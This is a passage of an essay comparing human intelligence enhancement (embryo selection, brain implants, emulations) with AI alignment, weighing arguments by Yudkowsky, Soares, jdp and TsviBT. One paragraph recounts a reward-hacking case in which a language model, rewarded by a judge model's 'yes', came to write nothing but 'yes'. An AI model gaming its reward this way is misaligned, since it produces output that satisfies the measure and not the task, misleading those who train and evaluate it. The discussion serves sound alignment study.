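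This is a good reason to trust someone with an IQ of 160 more than an AI, but a much weaker one at 300, which is more than 13 SD above average. We have no record of how such a person would treat everyone else. jdp's argument seems right about an IQ of 300, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it without contradiction, since they propose much smaller gains. It is more of a problem for TsviBT's target of 7 SD, which is probably beyond anyone now alive.

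The distinction between behaviour and intentions is hard to apply. A critic of Yudkowsky asked how anyone knows that an AI merely predicts what humans prefer and doesn't share their preferences. Someone answered that nobody knows, and that this is the problem. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution about AI, but it isn't evidence that AI systems don't share human preferences.

jdp's own work includes a clear example of how training can produce the wrong goal. jdp rewarded a language model when a second model, acting as a judge, answered "yes" to a question about its text. The judge was more likely to answer "yes" if the text already contained that word. The first model became more agreeable, then started every sentence with "yes" or something similar, and eventually wrote nothing else.

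Selecting embryos by predicted IQ also optimises for an imperfect measure. But the child would still get the rest of its motives from an ordinary human brain and upbringing, whereas repeated training on the measure came to determine all of the model's behaviour. This is probably the best answer to jdp's charge of inconsistency, though it becomes less reassuring as selection gets stronger.

### Genes, implants and emulations

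The argument from a shared brain architecture is strongest for genetic methods. A selected embryo has genetic variants that already exist in healthy people, and its brain develops as a whole. Yudkowsky's warning about changing one part of a working brain therefore applies less. There is also no earlier person whose values could drift, so parents would instead worry about what kind of person the child became.

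Very strong selection could change traits that nobody had measured. If the genetic scores for IQ and empathy had a correlation of −0.1, raising the IQ score by 10 SD would lower the empathy score by 1 SD. A severe lack of empathy that now affects 1 per cent of people could then affect as many as 9 per cent. The real correlation could just as well be positive, in which case enhanced children would tend to be kinder.

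Upbringing could cause problems even if the genetics went well. TsviBT suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless, or might want their children to serve a cause. The children could grow up selfish or nihilistic if other people persecuted them. Society might also be worse at teaching its values to people who are very different from everyone it has raised before.

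Methods that alter adult brains start with someone whose character other people already know, so researchers can choose altruistic volunteers and compare them before and after. But these methods change a brain that is already working, which Yudkowsky warned about.

Brain interfaces could weaken the shared-architecture argument further. In *Biological superintelligence the holy grail of AI safety*, one participant notes that implants could produce a hybrid thinker, part human and part AI, and that this may be hard to tell from ordinary enhancement, but finds the idea very attractive. However, only the biological part would come with human emotions. If the AI part did most of the planning, people would have to align it as they would any other AI.

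A faithful brain emulation would start with the values of the person it copied, but its programmers could change it far more easily than a biological brain. They could also test changes better, by running an altered copy through ten years of life in a few weeks and checking for madness that develops slowly before they changed anyone else. This would be a serious experiment on a person, who might suffer if it went wrong, and it wouldn't show how the copy would behave once it had real power.

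Soares and Yudkowsky have named uploading as a way to enhance people, though they defend human enhancement on the grounds that it is modest and slow. An emulation would fit that defense only if its owners chose to change it slowly, and a company with competitors would have a strong reason to change it faster.
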